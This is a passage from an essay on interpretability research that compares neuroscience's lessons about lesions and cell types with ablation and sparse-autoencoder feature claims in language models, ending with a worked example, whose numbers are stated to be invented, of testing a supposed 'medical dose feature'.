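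Their scale also shows a problem with switching a neuron "off". Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 4 for its false counterpart, so the neutral value is 5. Setting the activation to 0 gives the model an exaggerated signal for "false", at λ = −5, instead of just removing the signal for "true". Any damage that follows may come from that exaggerated signal.

Hu and colleagues usefully compare the songbirds with self-repair, but the two cases produce opposite errors. Silencing Nif made an inessential area look essential, while self-repair can make an important head look unimportant. A finch also readjusts over hours or days, whereas a model's weights stay the same after an ablation. The closest equivalent of a permanent lesion would be to remove a unit and then retrain the model without it. In a model, researchers can also use a control that wasn't available in the finches,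 holding every later component at its original value to measure what the missing part had contributed directly.

### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues proposed a general remedy in February 2026, based on the theory of causal inference. They divide claims into three levels. An associational claim is that some activity accompanies a behaviour. An interventional claim is that changing the activity changes the behaviour. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, for example that this prompt would have led to a refusal if one activation had been different. Evidence for a claim at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next.

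They also want researchers to state exactly what quantity they are estimating and which explanations their evidence can't tell apart. Rival SAE dictionaries, for example, can give the same results on the tests run so far and still differ on a test nobody has run.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the method supported. That share depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", so it measures loose language rather than false findings.

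Hu and colleagues, writing in November 2026, cover more of the route from an observation to a mechanism. They start from the warning that every result depends on how researchers measured it, and add five principles:

1. Treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
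4. Work out how the parts depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and networks, then reconsider the choice of unit.

A frontal area that helps mice plan movements shows how parts of the brain can depend on each other. Its left and right halves both prepare the next movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had without the silencing. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the mouse had to move. Each half can apparently keep the plan and restore it in the other. Researchers couldn't have learned this by silencing only one half.

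The principles are sensible, but they leave out the question of whether a category is separate from its neighbours, which caused most of the trouble with cell types. They also set no thresholds, so two teams could follow all five and still disagree about whether a cosine similarity of 0.7 counts as a match.

### One feature claim from start to finish

Suppose researchers train an SAE on a language model and find that the passages that most strongly activate latent 41 are all about doses of medicine. They want to announce a "medical dose feature". The numbers in this example are invented.

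Researchers first need a claim that could turn out to be false, for example that latent 41 is active when a text gives a dose and that the model uses it to predict units such as "mg". They then sample 200 passages from across the latent's whole activation range. In this example, 57 of the 60 passages with strong activations are about doses, but only 63 of the 140 with weaker activations are. Most of the others are recipes, and no gap in activation strength separates them from the dose passages. The researchers also collect 200 new passages that do contain doses. The latent is inactive on 40 of these, nearly all about insulin, so another latent may have absorbed the insulin cases.

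The description of latent 41 scores 0.84 for predicting its activity. The researchers repeat the whole search on 19 copies of the model with random weights, and the best "dose" latent they find scores 0.76. None of the 19 does as well as the real model, so *p* is 1/20, or 0.05, and the latent only just passes.

To test for reappearance, they can adapt the rule for fly neurons. A group of latents counts as one feature if each member is more like its counterpart in a second dictionary, trained from another seed, than like any latent outside the group in its own dictionary. Latent 77 responds to injections and latent 102 to recipes. The researchers compare directions by cosine:

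| Proposed feature | Closest latent outside it, same dictionary | Match in the second dictionary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 77, 0.82 | P, 0.74 | fails |
| 77 | 41, 0.82 | Q, 0.71 | fails |
| 41 and 77 together | 102, 0.35 | P and Q, at least 0.71 | passes |

The difference between latents 41 and 77 is smaller than the difference between two runs of the method, so only the pair is repeatable.

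The rule is too lenient for latents in one respect. Two fly neurons can easily be near-copies of each other, but an SAE tends not to learn near-copies because they add little. A latent whose closest neighbour has a cosine of 0.2 would therefore pass with a match of only 0.3, so the researchers also apply Li's removal test. Removing P and Q changes the output in almost the same way as removing 41 and 77, with an error of 0.18, below the limit of 0.25.

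They then look for latents that are active on the same passages in a second, separately trained model. The pair's combined activity has a correlation of 0.70 with its best match in that model, and of 0.40 with the most similar latent outside the pair in its own dictionary. They also make an independent measurement with the first model's output weights, which were not used to train the SAE. Through these weights, the pair's directions raise the scores of "mg" and "ml" more than those of nearly all other tokens.

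Finally, the researchers remove the pair. The average probability of the correct unit falls from 0.60 to 0.45 in dose passages, but only from 0.55 to 0.53 in recipes. Removing each of 100 random pairs with similar activity in turn never lowers the probability in dose passages below 0.57. When the researchers hold all later components at their original values, removing the pair lowers the probability in dose passages to 0.35. Later components had therefore compensated for 0.10 of the 0.25 loss.

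The evidence supports a narrower claim than the planned announcement. Two latents together carry information about amounts of medicine, with no sharp border between these and other amounts, and the model uses that information to select a unit. Latent 41 is not a feature on its own, and monitoring it alone would miss most mentions of insulin.

### The case against the analogy

Applying these tests to AI models doesn't strictly require neuroscience. Null models come from statistics, and Joshi and colleagues' three levels come from causal inference.

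The analogy can also mislead if people carry over neuroscience's findings along with its tests. Retinal cells of one type stay spaced apart as the tissue develops, but that is no reason to expect types in a language model, where the neurons in a layer have no positions. Models can also solve problems in ways that people wouldn't think of. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small model that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, by turning the numbers into waves. Researchers who looked only for the steps a person would use could have missed this method.

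*Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* advises readers to be very cautious about its comparisons and to watch for differences between the two fields. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* acknowledges that language models are easier to study than brains, since researchers can freeze and reset them, but says the two differ in fundamental ways. Whittington and Dorrell are more optimistic, and suggest that cheap experiments on artificial networks could replace some expensive ones on animals.

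That seems premature while it is unclear which constraints biological and artificial networks share. The brain cases are more useful to AI researchers as a record of mistakes. It took about a decade for someone to show that one population could produce the two peaks that seemed to separate simple and complex cells. The equivalent check on an AI feature is usually much quicker, so there is less excuse for skipping it.
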